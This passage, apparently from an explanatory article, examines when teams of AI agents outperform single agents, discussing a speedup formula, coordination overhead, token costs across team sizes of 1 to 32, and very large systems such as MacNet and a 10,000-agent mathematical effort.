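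This redundancy would waste effort even if messages added no overhead. It matters most when a firm puts a hundred consultants on one question, and much less when each consultant has a different client.

### Why the results differ

The task accounts for much of the disagreement. Zarov and colleagues give a formula for how long a team takes, relative to a single agent:

(1 − p) + p/(n·φ·q) + d

Here p is the share of the work that agents can divide between them, n is the number of agents, φ is the share of their time left for work, q is the share of that work that is useful, and d is any delay from coordination. With φ at 70%, no wasted work and no delay, nine agents finish about four times as fast as one agent if they can divide 90% of the job. If they can divide only 20%, they take 17% less time than one agent. In that case, a delay equal to 20% of the time one agent would take would make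 a team of any size slower than one agent.

Kim and colleagues measured success instead of speed, but their tasks differ in the same way. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news while another studies company filings. In the Minecraft task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team split this into researching the recipe, checking the supplies and making the object, although any agent could look up the recipe instantly and already see the supplies.

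Overhead also depends on how the agents are organised. Li and colleagues made every agent read everything, while the agents in *Avalon-M1* could choose which channels to follow. The *Avalon-M1* agents' training probably helped as well. When Zarov and colleagues put two models without this training into the same organisation, the models' scores fell on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The models in the other studies also lacked this training, so those results may overstate the overhead of future teams.

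But a better structure doesn't always reduce overhead. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) presents a team with a coordinator, specialised roles and few direct conversations between specialists. The team used about as much text as other team structures and produced work of comparable quality, but took longer. The paper's argument for limiting conversations is that n agents form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 28 for eight agents and 496 for 32. In real teams, far fewer of those pairs may talk to each other.

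The same study shows that the conclusion can depend on the range of team sizes tested. Wu and colleagues had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications and counted the tokens they processed. Tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose. A study that stopped at eight would have found total tokens growing more slowly than team size, but beyond eight they grew faster.

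However, tokens per agent are a poor guide to the best team size. If an application needs a fixed amount of work, each agent in a larger team will use fewer tokens simply because it does a smaller part. The firm pays for the total, which rose throughout as the team grew. One agent was therefore cheapest, and adding more was worthwhile only if the team finished sooner or built something better.

### Beyond small teams

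Most of these experiments used fewer than ten agents, and the largest used 32. A few other systems have been much larger. Li and colleagues describe one called MacNet, in which information passes only between neighbouring agents in a network. Its performance followed an S-shaped curve as the number of agents grew to hundreds or thousands. The gains eventually levelled off, but messages didn't overwhelm the agents.

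The largest example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about the motion of fluids. According to Zarov and colleagues, the group that produced the company's final proof had around 10,000 agents running at once. They can't all have kept in regular contact with each other. If contact with one other agent took just 0.01% of an agent's time, or under nine seconds a day, contact with the other 9,999 would have taken almost all of its time.

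A group that size must therefore limit who talks to whom, perhaps by dividing the problem among smaller teams or having agents read only a few shared results. Zarov and colleagues mention the group to show how large such systems can grow. They cite no attempt by a single agent or a smaller group on the same problem, so a hundred agents might have found the proof too.
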